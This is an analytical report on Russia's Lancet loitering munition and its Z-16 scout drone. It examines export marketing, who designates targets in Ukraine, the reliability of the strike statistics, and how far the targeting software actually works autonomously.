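# ZALA's Lancet reconnaissance-strike complex: who finds the targets, and how autonomous the weapon is

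## What does ZALA sell as the Lancet reconnaissance-strike complex?

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait in the air before diving into a target and destroying itself. It is made by ZALA, a drone company in the Russian city of Izhevsk that Aleksandr Zakharov founded in 2003. For years ZALA mainly made camera drones. The interior ministry took the first production model in 2006, and the gas company Gazprom used others to monitor its pipelines. When the Lancet appeared in 2019, ZALA was part of the Kalashnikov Concern, an arms maker known for its rifles that belongs to the state corporation Rostec. ZALA's current tie to Kalashnikov is less clear. ZALA now presents itself as a group of companies under its own name, and *Rosoboronexport’s International Arms Sales Status Uncertain* (Daly, 2026) lists the two as separate exhibitors at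 an arms fair in Riyadh.

Russian forces tried the Lancet in Syria from about 2020 and have used it in Ukraine since 2022, mostly against artillery, armoured vehicles and air defences. ZALA now offers the Lancet to foreign armies as part of a reconnaissance-strike complex (RUK, in the Russian abbreviation), which links a reconnaissance system to a weapon so that the weapon can quickly hit the targets the system finds.

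Soviet military theorists worked out that idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, was its best-known advocate. They had long-range missiles and airborne radars in mind, but the reasoning also applies to small electric drones. Tank columns and howitzers move, so an army that has to pass a report of a target's position through several headquarters will often fire after the target has left. The drone specialist Denis Fedutinov made this case for the Lancet in September 2026, at an arms fair where it was on show. According to Lenta.ru's *Создателей «Ланцета» назвали мировой элитой в сфере БПЛА* (2026), he argued that less time passes between finding a target and hitting it because the munitions work in one loop with reconnaissance drones. Lenta.ru reports no figure for the time saved.

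### The package and its names

The fullest list of what the system includes comes from its first showing abroad, in Baku in September 2024. Novichkov (2024), in *ADEX 2024*, names the Z-16E reconnaissance drone, two types of munition called Izdeliye ("Item") 51E and 52E, a catapult, a ground control station, an antenna, a charging station with batteries, exchangeable cameras and thermal imagers, and spare parts. Novichkov does not say how many munitions come with each drone, so when Russian officials count their prospects in "systems", outsiders cannot work out how many aircraft that means.

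The list has since grown. Novichkov (2025), in *Dubai Airshow 2025*, counts four munitions for the November 2025 show: the 51E, the 52E and a version of each with a thermal imager for guidance, marked IR for infrared (IK in some reports, which transliterate the Russian letters). There was also a new single-use launcher. ZALA's own account of the show (2025) mentions two munitions, while TASS's *Lancet-E strike system authorized for exports* (2026) has three. One possible reason for the difference is that the infrared models are the current versions of the 51E and 52E. A representative of Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, told Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, that the upgraded 51E is the 51E-IR and the upgraded 52E is the 52E-IR.

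Matching these labels to the 2019 names is even harder. ZALA launched the weapon as the Lancet-1 and the larger Lancet-3. Grey Dynamics' *Lancet 3* equates the Lancet-1 with Item 51 and the Lancet-3 with Item 52. The match between the Lancet-3 and Item 52 is plausible, because the Lancet-3 of 2019 and today's 52E-IR both carry 3 kg. The match between the Lancet-1 and Item 51 is not plausible, because the Lancet-1 carried 1 kg, while the 51E-IR, which is larger than the 52E-IR, carries 5 kg according to the figures Mandal was given.

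The reconnaissance drone goes by several names. ZALA's older catalogue number for this family of small fixed-wing aircraft is 421-16, and the 421-16E is one line within it. Z-16 is the newer name, and Z-16E is the export version in the Lancet package. The E in 421-16E does not mean "export", since the Russian military itself flew a 421-16E5G that Ukrainian forces shot down in April 2023. ZALA's product page for the Z-16E does not use the old number, so any match between a particular 421-16E and a particular Z-16 is an inference.

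The Russian and export drones also differ slightly. ZALA says the export Z-16E can fly for 3.5 hours. Defensemirror.com's *ZALA Unveils "Deeply Modernized" Z-16 Recon Drone for Frontline Use* (2025) reports more than four hours for the version ZALA released in May 2025 for Russia's own forces.

### Why two aircraft

Endurance is the clearest reason to sell reconnaissance and strike drones as a pair. Army Recognition (2019) listed flight times of 40 minutes for the Lancet-3 and 30 minutes for the Lancet-1. By November 2022, it listed 40 to 60 minutes for the Lancet-3. In its latest export figures, announced before the Dubai show, ZALA said flight times had doubled, according to TASS's *Lancet-E munitions' flight endurance doubled* (2025).

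| Aircraft | Flight time | Stated range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-16E | 3.5 hours | 50 km | ZALA |
| 51E and its infrared version, 2025 | 50 minutes | 45 km | TASS |
| 52E and its infrared version, 2025 | 30 minutes | 35 km | TASS |
| Lancet-3, 2019 | 40 minutes | 40 km | Army Recognition |

The doubling is hard to reconcile with the older figures. If 50 minutes is twice the previous flight time, the earlier 51E flew for 25 minutes, well short of what the manufacturer claimed for the Lancet-3 six years before. The first export model may have been that limited because of its heavier load, or the manufacturer may be exaggerating the improvement.

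Either way, the scout can stay in the air much longer than the munition, and travel time widens the gap. For example, a stretch of road 40 km from the launch point might need watching from noon to six. At its listed speed of 70 to 100 km/h, a Z-16E spends 48 to 69 minutes flying out and back, which leaves more than two hours and twenty minutes over the road. Three flights would cover the afternoon, and because the Z-16E lands by parachute, one aircraft could make all three if the gaps for changing batteries were acceptable. A Lancet-3 flying at 80 to 110 km/h takes 22 to 30 minutes to reach the road and has 10 to 18 minutes left when it arrives. Watching the road with munitions alone would take 20 to 36 of them, launched one after another. A 51E with 50 minutes of flight at the same speed would reduce that to 13 to 18.

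These calculations use brochure figures and ignore wind, climbing and reserves, so both aircraft would do worse in practice. The Lancet can search, but using it to search for long is very expensive, and more exact figures would not change that. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the Center for a New American Security, put the price of a Lancet in 2023 at about 3 million roubles, then roughly $35,000. Twenty of them would cost $700,000, all of it spent on watching a road if they found no target and none came back.

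ZALA lists relaying commands, telemetry and video among the Z-16E's functions, so the scout drone also links the Lancet to its operators.

### From a weapon that finds its own target to a "closed loop"

The Lancet's original advertising mentioned none of this. In its June 2019 launch text, carried in Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), Kalashnikov described a weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". It listed a reconnaissance module among the system's parts but mentioned no second aircraft. In an article that summer, ZALA said the Lancet was capable of "independent reconnaissance" and described loitering munitions in general as machines that fly over a battlefield, detect a target on their own and dive at it.

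Even then, company statements allowed for more human involvement than the slogan did. Air Recognition reported in July 2019 that, according to Zakharov, the Lancet could independently detect "the assigned target", meaning one that somebody had already picked. Kalashnikov's director, Vladimir Dmitriev, pointed out that a television link lets an operator steer the munition even in the last stage of flight. Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone* still repeated the slogan in August 2021. By late 2022, when the Lancet was in use in Ukraine, Army Recognition said it could do its own reconnaissance "or work in tandem with a reconnaissance drone".

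Rosoboronexport offers the reconnaissance drone and the loitering munition together for export as the Lancet-E. It first presented the system in August 2024 at the Army 2024 forum in Russia, and Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024* (2024) lists the Z-16E drone first among its parts. In its notice of the Baku show a month later, Rosoboronexport (2024) still called it a "loitering munition system", but the videos at Baku showed the drone finding the target and an operator guiding the munition to it.

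*IDEX 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) describes a three-part "reconnaissance and strike system" shown at the IDEX fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, now with added artificial intelligence. It also reports that the stand displayed official combat statistics for the first time. By November, in Dubai, ZALA was advertising a "closed-loop system" that ran from reconnaissance to strike, and Rosoboronexport, as quoted in ZALA's *Rosoboronexport* (2025), called it "not just a product, but a comprehensive tactical ecosystem".

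ZALA uses "closed loop" to mean that one supplier provides the systems for every step from search to strike. A buyer cannot tell from the term whether people still carry out those steps. ZALA still promises a machine that finds targets, but it now makes that claim mostly about the other aircraft in the complex, not the Lancet. In the show that ZALA (2025) staged at Dubai, with the president of the United Arab Emirates in the audience, the Z-16E identified targets autonomously and the Lancets then destroyed them.

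### Has anyone bought it?

There is no public sign of a foreign buyer. In November 2023 Alexander Mikheev, the head of Rosoboronexport, said that Russia was not exporting the Lancet because demand from its own forces was too high. He opened the export campaign in August 2024, but deliveries would still have to wait until the Russian armed forces had what they needed. Rosoboronexport saw a market for more than 1,000 systems, and Mikheev also offered licensed or joint production in the customer's country.

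ZALA told TASS in Riyadh on 8 February 2026 that the system had received its official authorisation and could now go to foreign partners "as a ready technical solution". By then Rosoboronexport had already been marketing it for a year and a half, and ZALA had shown it in more than ten countries. In May the Federal Service for Military-Technical Cooperation, which supervises Russian arms exports, expected to sign contracts with several African and Middle Eastern states before the end of the year, according to TASS's *Russia plans to sign contracts on Lancet-E munition with Africa, Mideast countries* (2026).

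The Lancet-E then appeared at exhibitions in Egypt in early September, in South Africa a week later, as Life.ru's *С машинным зрением и связью на 50 км* (2026) reports, and again in Baku at the end of the month. *Российские «Ланцет», «Куб» и «Цитадель» представили на выставке ADEX в Баку* (2026), a report on the Baku show by the Russian defence ministry's television channel Звезда, mentions planned talks on military cooperation but no sale.

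Two claims from this period could be mistaken for reports of Lancet sales abroad. At the Egyptian show ZALA promoted a Lancet already in use in Africa, but Lenta.ru's *Используемый в Африке «Ланцет» представили в Египте* (2026) identifies the users as soldiers of the Russian defence ministry's own Africa Corps. In January 2026 Mikheev said that Rosoboronexport had signed export contracts for "a number of UAVs", but he did not name the aircraft (Rostec, 2026). An undisclosed sale remains possible. Russia has stopped reporting its arms exports to the United Nations, Daly notes, so outsiders have lost one of the usual ways of finding out.

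### What the seller gains

A customer who buys the complex pays for a drone, a ground station, launchers and spares as well as munitions, then buys more munitions as they are used up. Switching to another company's munitions would also be awkward if the control station and relay are ZALA's. This part of the commercial logic is an inference from what the complex includes, and no Russian official puts it this way.

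The bundle also widens the market. An army with its own good reconnaissance might want only the munition, but the Russian agency is courting African and Middle Eastern states, some of which may have few drones that can find a target and relay its position in time. With a Lancet alone, such a buyer would have about 15 minutes of flight to search for a target.

ZALA relies heavily on the Lancet's combat record to sell the complex. By the company's count, the Lancet had hit 3,000 targets by February 2025 and more than 4,000 by November. ZALA displays these figures to customers, so they may be inflated. Russian crews also had other aircraft finding targets for them, and a customer who bought the munition alone would have no reason to expect the same results, a point on which ZALA's 2025 sales pitch is more honest than its 2019 one.

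Rosoboronexport similarly sells Kalashnikov's KUB-2E munition with the Skat-350M, a drone that handles reconnaissance, guidance and signal relay, according to Rostec's (2026) preview of the Riyadh show. Although ZALA markets the Z-16E with the Lancet, it has posted well over a hundred combat videos on the drone's product page, and their titles suggest that the drone supports howitzers, rocket artillery, Iskander missiles and aircraft dropping glide bombs at least as often as it supports the Lancet.

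## Who finds and designates the targets in Ukraine?

Russian accounts of Lancet strikes usually describe two crews. One flies a reconnaissance drone and finds the target, and the other launches the Lancet. The accounts include much less information about who decides to attack.

### One strike, role by role

*Russian Defense Ministry*, an English summary on ZALA's website of the ministry's account, gives the fullest official description. According to a Russian commander whose account ZALA published, "external pilots", who fly the Z-16 drone from the ground, watch the front line and the area behind it around the clock. When an object such as a howitzer, the kind of weapon Lancets have attacked most often, comes into view, the crew sends on its coordinates. The commander calls the object a "potential target" at this stage. ZALA's summary does not specify whether a pilot or software spots it,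 though ZALA lists automatic target acquisition among the drone's features.

The coordinates and a video feed go to a command post. The ministry then speaks of strikes on "confirmed targets", so somebody has confirmed the potential target. This step is target designation, and the rest of the strike depends on it, but neither the ministry nor ZALA identifies who does it. The most likely candidate is an officer at the command post. Coordinates alone would be enough to direct a munition, so the video is probably sent so that someone at the post can look at the howitzer before approving the attack. The ministry does not explain what this check consists of, and "potential" and "confirmed" may be loose translations.

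A Lancet crew then gets the task. Junior Sergeant Denis Tartumashev, an operator whom ZALA quotes in its summary, lists tanks, artillery and ground control stations among the usual targets and says "we've hit everything". On 3 September 2026 Звезда, also citing the ministry, reported that a crew of the 90th Guards Tank Division had destroyed dozens of Ukrainian vehicles "with the help of" the Lancet. Both reports describe the soldiers as carrying out the strikes and the munition as their tool. An army that wants to honour its soldiers would put it that way whatever the software did, so the wording is weak evidence. It would help more to know whether the Lancet's operator, seeing the howitzer through the munition's camera, has to approve the target again or can call off the attack, but the ministry's description does not cover this.

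While the Lancet is on its way, the Z-16 stays in the area, relays the munition's signals and films the impact. The Russian military calls this filming "objective control". If the strike fails, the Z-16's operator orders another one, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. None of these sources identifies who makes any other decision in the sequence.

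It also gives the scout's crew more authority than the ministry's version does. Both versions could be right, since the command post may approve the howitzer once and then leave the Z-16's operator to call for more munitions until one hits. Units may also work differently. The commander in ZALA's account led a system that included both Z-16s and Lancets, and the two crews in such a unit might need little outside permission.

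### One operator's account

On 15 August 2026 the website of the state news channel Vesti published a short interview with a senior Russian drone operator, call sign Кэтл ("Ketl"). In *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"* (Mironov, 2026), the operator says that a ZALA drone takes off, stays over the target and provides a relay, and that the Lancet then flies in. Ketl also says that the crew guided one Lancet "literally to the ground".

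The interview does not name the model of drone. If it was a Z-16, "hangs over" must mean circling, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover. A bigger limitation is that Ketl's story starts when the crew already knows where the target is. The operator explains how the Lancet reaches the target but not who chose it.

The relay has good support from outside Russia. For *Mass Precision Strike*, also published by RUSI, Bronk and Watling (2024) interviewed Ukrainian commanders and specialists and inspected a Lancet-3 in Ukraine in the summer of 2023. They report that Lancets are big enough to carry an antenna for working with relay drones. They explain that a relay is useful because radio command links generally work only in line of sight. As a munition descends, hills and trees can block its link to a distant ground station, while a drone circling above still has a clear view of it. A crew could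 therefore plausibly keep control almost to the ground.

Bronk and Watling, however, write that the Lancet-3M can home in on the target autonomously after object designation. ZALA makes a similar claim, in an article by Balakirev in *Zala*, about attacks in which the radio link breaks. Ketl's crew may have steered by hand because it preferred to, because the relay made it possible, or because its Lancets were an older model. One soldier's account cannot show whether manual steering or autonomous homing is more common.

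The best outside evidence on who finds the targets comes from Ukrainians. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote in November 2023 that Lancets were hard to counter when they attacked targets that other Russian reconnaissance drones had illuminated, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Two days later, former president Petro Poroshenko asked the public for 150 million hryvnias, about $4.2 million, to build a new jamming station that he promised would "blind Zala and Orlan" so that those drones could no longer direct Lancets at Ukrainian positions.

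Both men were asking for equipment, and Poroshenko had a reason to exaggerate what his station could do. But jamming the scouts only makes sense as a defence against Lancets if the Lancets depend on the scouts. Both statements also predate the export campaign by most of a year, so Ukrainians were describing the pairing of scouts and Lancets before ZALA began selling it abroad.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans are a somewhat weaker check on the Russian account. They interviewed Ukrainians and colleagues, but they based their description of Z-16 and Lancet teams partly on videos in the Russian media. Where they agree with the ministry, both may be describing the same footage.

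Some Ukrainian testimony, however, suggests that the Lancet finds targets itself. Oleksandr, an air defence specialist in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, told the Kyiv Independent that even when equipment is hidden in bushes, the Lancet sees its outline from far away and dives at it. But a soldier on the ground sees only the dive. A reconnaissance drone could have found the vehicle an hour earlier, and an operator could have been watching the Lancet's camera throughout.

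Oleksandr could still be right about some strikes. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report cases in which Russian crews sent Lancets out alone to search for targets with the onboard camera, but do not say how many. Even in those cases, a person may have been doing the searching, since the camera can send its picture to an operator.

### Other scouts and other weapons

Drones other than the Z-16 can also find targets for the Lancet. Describing an ordinary strike in late 2023, the Kyiv Independent wrote that the Orlan-10 and the SuperCam, reconnaissance drones from other Russian manufacturers, find targets before a crew launches the Lancet. If the reconnaissance crew and the Lancet crew belong to different units, a command post also has to pass the target's position from one to the other.

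Combat videos show the Z-16 also working with weapons other than the Lancet. In a summary of strikes in January 2026, ZALA (2026) attributes the Lancet's success to its "deep integration" with the Z-16, and adds that the same drones guide other weapons, from artillery to heavy drones, and film the results.

ZALA's lists often don't distinguish between finding a target and the smaller role of filming the strike. For example, a Telegram post titled *ZALA Z-16 UAV Provided Objective Control of Airstrikes* credited the drone with filming the results after three FAB-500 bombs hit buildings in the town of Orekhov that, according to ZALA, housed Ukrainian troops. Someone else could have chosen those buildings days earlier. A long list of weapons that the Z-16 "supports" is therefore weak evidence of how often its crews found the target.

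This looser arrangement adds a decision missing from the ministry's description. When a Z-16 crew reports a howitzer, the army can attack it with shells, a bomb, a missile or a Lancet. Presumably someone at the command post chooses the weapon before the Lancet crew hears about the howitzer.

One recent case does not easily fit the two-aircraft scheme. Ukrainian forces shot down a drone over Kyiv on 16 March 2026, and military intelligence identified the wreckage as a Lancet, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). Kyiv is about 200 km from the nearest Russian territory, twice the range that the defence ministry claims for the complex. Ukrainian intelligence took the find as a possible sign that Russia had upgraded the weapon. The crew may have been aiming at a fixed target, which needs no scout on the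 day, or used some other relay. The wreckage does not show who gave the Lancet its target.

### When "Lancet" means the whole complex

ZALA's English pages read like unedited machine translations, so anyone who relies on them can easily get the division of labour wrong. In its summary for February 2026, ZALA (2026) refers to the work of the "Lancet barrage munitions calculations". The Russian word расчёт means both a calculation and a weapon's crew, so the phrase almost certainly refers to the people who operate the Lancet. The January summary lists "UAS", an abbreviation for uncrewed aircraft, among types of gun, where the original probably had САУ, the Russian abbreviation for a self-propelled gun.

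Such mistakes are mostly harmless, but the name "Lancet" causes more serious confusion. The headline on ZALA's version of the ministry report says the "ZALA Lancet performs a full cycle of missions", which a reader could take to mean that the munition does its own reconnaissance. According to the text below it, the Z-16 does the reconnaissance.

Checking the original Russian helps only partly, because ZALA uses the same name for the munition and the complex in Russian too. In September 2026 Lenta.ru ran a headline about the effectiveness of the "Lancet" that "looks through trees". The summary below it describes drones "from the Lancet reconnaissance-strike complex" (дроны из состава разведывательно-ударного комплекса «Ланцет») that can find targets in poor visibility, which could mean the Z-16, the munition or both. A statement that "the Lancet" found a target is therefore evidence about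 the munition only when the context shows that the name doesn't refer to the whole complex.

### What the strike counts show

Most published statistics on Lancet strikes come from LostArmour, where users collect videos of Lancets in use. Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes the website as pro-Russian, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production* explains how it gathers the videos. The table compares LostArmour's February 2024 tally with the one www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* reported in January 2025.

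| LostArmour's count | To 28 February 2024 | To January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,163 | 2,806 |
| Target destroyed | 363 | 738 |
| Target damaged | 615 | 1,444 |
| Missed | 92 | 207 (remainder) |
| Result unknown | 93 (remainder) | 417 |

The remainders are estimates, calculated by subtracting the published categories from the total. On these figures, the share of hits fell from 84% to 78%, while the share of misses hardly changed and the share of strikes with no filmed result rose from 8% to 15%.

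Defensemirror.com's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) reports that the total had passed 4,000 uses by November 2025, but does not name the analysts who counted. Its count of destroyed equipment is too high to be credible if LostArmour's earlier results are roughly right. It lists more than 2,200 artillery pieces, rocket launchers, air defence systems and infantry vehicles, not counting tanks. LostArmour had recorded 738 destroyed targets of every kind by January 2025. Even if each of the roughly 1,200 uses since then had destroyed a target, the number destroyed would be below 2,000. The list probably includes equipment that Lancets only damaged, and perhaps some that they missed.

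The hit counts ZALA advertises seem to have a similar problem. ZALA's *2,000 Lancets have been used by the Russian Army* celebrates LostArmour's milestones and correctly says that the site counts openly published episodes of use. However, ZALA advertised 3,000 hits a few weeks after LostArmour had reached 2,806 uses, and 4,000 hits when the published number of uses was just over 4,000. The company most likely presented the number of uses as the number of hits. At LostArmour's success rate, 3,000 uses would mean about 2,330 hits.

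Even that rate is probably too high. Russian units and media decide which videos to publish, and they have little reason to show failures. A hit on film may also do less damage than it appears to. One Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times while it still worked, according to a RUSI report quoted in RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024). Oryx (2022), an open-source project that documents equipment losses, also used to record misses by Russian loitering munitions but has stopped.

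Researchers still use LostArmour's data because there is little else. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared weekly Lancet counts with Russian shelling and found weak negative correlations of about -0.3 in three sectors of the front. When they tested whether Lancet use came before the drop in shelling, the result was not statistically significant. Video counts are also an uncertain measure, because Lancet strikes may not have increased in a week when more were published.

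LostArmour's totals do not record who found each target, and published videos are likely to overstate how often a reconnaissance drone was present, because much of the footage comes from these drones. In October 2023, for instance, one filmed what appears to be a Lancet hitting a Ukrainian Su-25 jet at an airfield about 65 km from Russian-held territory. A Lancet that hunts alone has no second aircraft to film the strike, and its own camera stops working on impact. Some of the 417 strikes with unknown results may have been solo hunts, but results would also be unknown if a reconnaissance drone lost its link or had to leave early.

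## What do the Lancet and the Z-16 do without an operator?

ZALA could mean any of four things when it calls the Lancet autonomous. Software might search an area for objects, recognise one as a howitzer, choose that howitzer for attack, or keep the munition aimed at it after a person has chosen it. ZALA and the Russian media have claimed all four at various times. There is good evidence that the Lancet can stay on a chosen target, and some evidence that it can recognise types of vehicle. The evidence that the Lancet or the Z-16 searches by itself comes almost entirely from ZALA, and the claim that software chooses the target depends on one reading of a few ambiguous sentences.

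### How ZALA's munitions got the "AI" label

Reports first applied the label to a different weapon, the KUB, a loitering munition that ZALA launched a few months before the Lancet. In March 2022, as photographs of crashed KUBs circulated from Kyiv, the magazine WIRED reported that the manufacturer claimed the KUB could identify targets using artificial intelligence. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) traced such reports to a Kalashnikov fact sheet from August 2019, which describes "artificial intelligence visual identification", a technology that ZALA was developing at the time, but does not mention the KUB. CSIS, a Washington think tank, assessed the WIRED story in an article titled *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*.

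The KUB may still rely heavily on software to identify targets. Kalashnikov says it attacks coordinates entered by hand or uses "an image from a target guidance payload". Bode and Watts think the second option could mean that the crew loads a picture of a type of target and the munition looks for a match. They could not establish whether a person checks the match before the strike.

ZALA advertised the Lancet-3 as able to locate and strike "a given target" autonomously. But that phrase is as vague as the "assigned target" Zakharov spoke of in 2019. It could mean one particular howitzer or anything that fits a general description of howitzers. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. For the Lancet-3, they also list a function that lets an operator inspect the target before the strike, so even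 as described, the weapon left room for human approval.

The claims became bolder in 2023, when reports described a more advanced Lancet called Item 53 (Izdeliye 53). EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* cites ZALA officials as saying that Item 53 could communicate with other drones and attack as part of a swarm. If the munitions in a swarm divided the targets among themselves, software would choose which munition attacks which target. However, ZALA's export packages since 2024 have not included an Item 53, and ZALA has since described its software as working with one munition and an operator.

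### Staying on a chosen target

In October 2023 Russian Telegram channels drew attention to videos of Lancets hitting a rocket launcher and a self-propelled howitzer. A green box surrounded the aiming mark, with the message "target acquired". EurAsian Times concluded that the Lancet had identified and struck both without human intervention, but the picture would look the same if an operator had picked out the target on the screen and the software had then locked on and followed it.

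Ukrainian jamming was cutting the Lancet's control signal, which gave Russia a reason to want a target lock. According to Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*, Russia presented AI as the answer to the jamming. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, also gives jamming as the reason for machine vision on drones generally, and dates Russia's first use of the technology to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023.

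The early lock did not always work. SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) describes a case in which the lock moved from a vehicle to a pile of debris. This failure is better evidence of automation than most of the successes, because a person could have steered any of the munitions that hit their targets but is unlikely to have switched from a vehicle to debris.

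In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling reported in Forbes that the boxes had disappeared from new videos. According to a summary on Best of AI, he suggested that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone*, also based on the Forbes article, mentions videos in which the Lancet missed or went for something else. *The revolution that wasn't* (Freedberg, 2024) reports that Samuel Bendett thought Hambling's account was accurate, but Hambling had also interviewed Bendett for the story, so his support is not fully independent. A recall is plausible, but Russian units could also have kept using the lock and published footage without the display.

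By August 2025 ZALA was calling the Lancet's targeting "fully automatic", in a statement carried by www1.ru (2025). It explained there that the operator points to an object and the Lancet then holds it as its target. Another text on ZALA's website, based on TASS material, calls the guidance "semiautomatic". Both terms seem to mean a target lock, and "semiautomatic" describes it better.

ZALA gave its fullest account at a naval show in June 2026. Lenta.ru quotes the company as saying that its recognition and guidance system, IRRA, marks potential targets. Once the operator confirms one, the system locks on to it and follows it by itself. If the radio link then breaks, the munition can still finish the attack.

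Operator confirmation therefore comes before the target lock, but readers could easily have missed it. Lenta.ru wrote in its headline that the Lancet could complete an attack "even without human participation". Balakirev used a similar headline on the Vesti website and didn't mention the confirmation in the article. Both cite TASS, but only Balakirev includes "without human participation" in the quotation from the company, so the phrase may be ZALA's or an editor may have added it.

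How long the Lancet flies without supervision depends on how far from the target the link breaks. ZALA puts its diving speed at up to 300 km/h, and at that speed it covers a kilometre in 12 seconds. Even in that short time, a civilian car could pull up beside the target, and nobody could call off the attack.

When the link holds, the operator can watch throughout. A defence ministry text on ZALA's Telegram channel says that the operator sees the target point on the screen until impact. A Lancet crew chief with the call sign "Arbalet" said on ZALA's website that "the artificial intelligence captures the target, we press the combat mode". His account is consistent with the system locking on and a human then giving a command, but he doesn't say who picked the target.

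Arbalet also put the chance of a hit at 99.9%. In LostArmour's collection, which probably overstates the Lancet's accuracy, about 7% of the strikes up to January 2025 missed. Newer software may do better, but one crew could not know that its hit rate is 99.9%. Being 95% sure that the rate is at least that high would take about 3,000 hits in a row, and ZALA's website credits each crew with dozens of destroyed vehicles.

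In November 2026 ZALA cited operators who said that Lancets strike within one metre of the aiming point, according to Lenta.ru. Even if that is right, it measures how accurately the munition flies to whatever it has locked on to, so a hit on the middle of a pile of debris would count as equally accurate.

### Recognising what the camera sees

About two weeks after reporting the apparent recall, Hambling described a new display that showed the names of vehicles instead of the general "target lock" message. SOFX lists the 2S1 Gvozdika, a self-propelled howitzer, and the Leopard 2 tank among the names. According to Best of AI's *Russian Kamikaze Drone Now Seems To Identify Its Own Targets* (2024), Hambling suggested that the new system might work faster and more reliably than a human observer.

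The labels are better evidence of automatic target recognition than a plain box, since software can follow an object without identifying it. Software is the more natural explanation for the names, though an operator or a video editor could have added them. The videos do not show how often the names are wrong. Even a correct name can leave out which side owns the vehicle, the most important fact. Russia and Ukraine both use the Gvozdika, so software that recognises one must still work that out or leave it to a person.

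In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets and still relied on human intelligence. This seems to contradict the displays from a year earlier, unless the institute meant the harder task of telling a legitimate target from other objects.

ZALA has claimed that ability too. Novichkov reported in February 2025 that the improved complex could recognise "military and civilian targets", but mentioned no test. In October 2026 Vadim Shevchuk, a ZALA representative, made a more modest claim in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, saying that the aircraft could classify a target as armour or as a light wheeled vehicle (Biryukov, 2026, *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой*). The second category would include civilian vans as well as army pickups.

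The Russian Telegram channel Military Chronicle drew a tentative conclusion from a video of a strike by the 42nd Motor Rifle Division in August 2026. It wrote that, from the detection range and "indirect signs", "one may suppose" that the Lancet gathers several parameters of a target and then classifies the object as suitable to hit. Lenta.ru quoted this cautious wording but opened its report by stating that Lancets "are capable" of gathering the parameters automatically. Military Chronicle has made generous claims about the Lancet before. In October 2023, a few months before the apparent recall, it said that Lancets with target recognition were already operating automatically over the battlefield.

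ZALA does not appear to have published an error rate for any version of its recognition software, so outsiders cannot tell how much work is left for the operator who confirms the target. If a drone filmed 500 vehicles, five of them military, and the software marked 95% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones, it would mark about five military vehicles and 25 civilian ones. Five out of every six marks would be wrong. With rates of 99% and 1%, half would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and a road near the front may carry hardly any civilian traffic, but they show why a high accuracy figure alone would not be enough to work out how many false marks the operator has to reject.

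Any published rate would also go out of date. Shevchuk says ZALA trains its AI on new material from the front every day and that each new drone will be a little smarter than the last. Retraining can introduce errors as well as remove them, so a buyer would need test results for the version it received.

### Searching

In February 2025 Novichkov reported that AI in the munitions themselves provided "automatic search and identification of priority targets". Nine months later, at Dubai, the main new software ZALA announced was machine vision that lets the Z-16E drone automatically detect, identify and track targets. Novichkov, reporting on the same launch, also placed these algorithms in the Z-16E. The drone is the obvious place for search software because it can stay up for hours.

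ZALA says that drones in service have such software too. Its *Intelligence reconnaissance* cites Z-16 operators near Kherson who report that IRRA "instantly identifies priority targets" and sends the data to strike units. The name IRRA therefore covers software on both the scout and the Lancet. ZALA also uses it for a system on the T-16, a civilian drone that monitors energy facilities. Knowing that an aircraft "has IRRA" is therefore not enough to tell which of the four jobs its software does.

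In November 2026 ZALA introduced Arsenal, an onboard computer with its own software. According to the press release, carried by CNews (2026) as *ZALA представила новую бортовую платформу «Арсенал»*, Arsenal can autonomously search for, detect, classify and track objects on camera and thermal images. It works with all types of ZALA drone, presumably including the Lancet.

The release adds that the software can guide loitering munitions. In the Russian sentence, "autonomously" clearly applies to searching and tracking, but less clearly to guidance. The platform displays the speed, size, direction and distance of moving objects on a screen, so ZALA expects somebody to be watching at least some of the time. Lenta.ru's headline was that ZALA drones "will strike" without satellite navigation, but the report below it is mostly about finding objects and working out the drone's own position.

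A blog post on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Разбираем ZALA Арсенал* (2026), points out that ZALA has not explained how Arsenal calculates distances and real sizes, a task that requires more than an image-recognition neural network. It also says that recognition depends on light, visibility and how closely an object resembles the training examples.

Arsenal could change what people at the command post see. ZALA says that processing images on board removes the need to send everything to the ground constantly. At present, the Z-16's video probably lets an officer look at a howitzer before approving an attack. If a future Z-16 sent only images of the objects its software had marked, the officer could reject a mistaken mark but would never learn about a vehicle the software had missed. ZALA has not said it plans to do this.

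In most accounts of actual strikes, people still do the searching. In one ZALA post from mid-2026, Z-16 operators found two howitzers hidden among trees and passed their positions to Lancet crews. IRRA then helped the crews hit the howitzers. The operators may have had software help during the search, but ZALA does not mention any.

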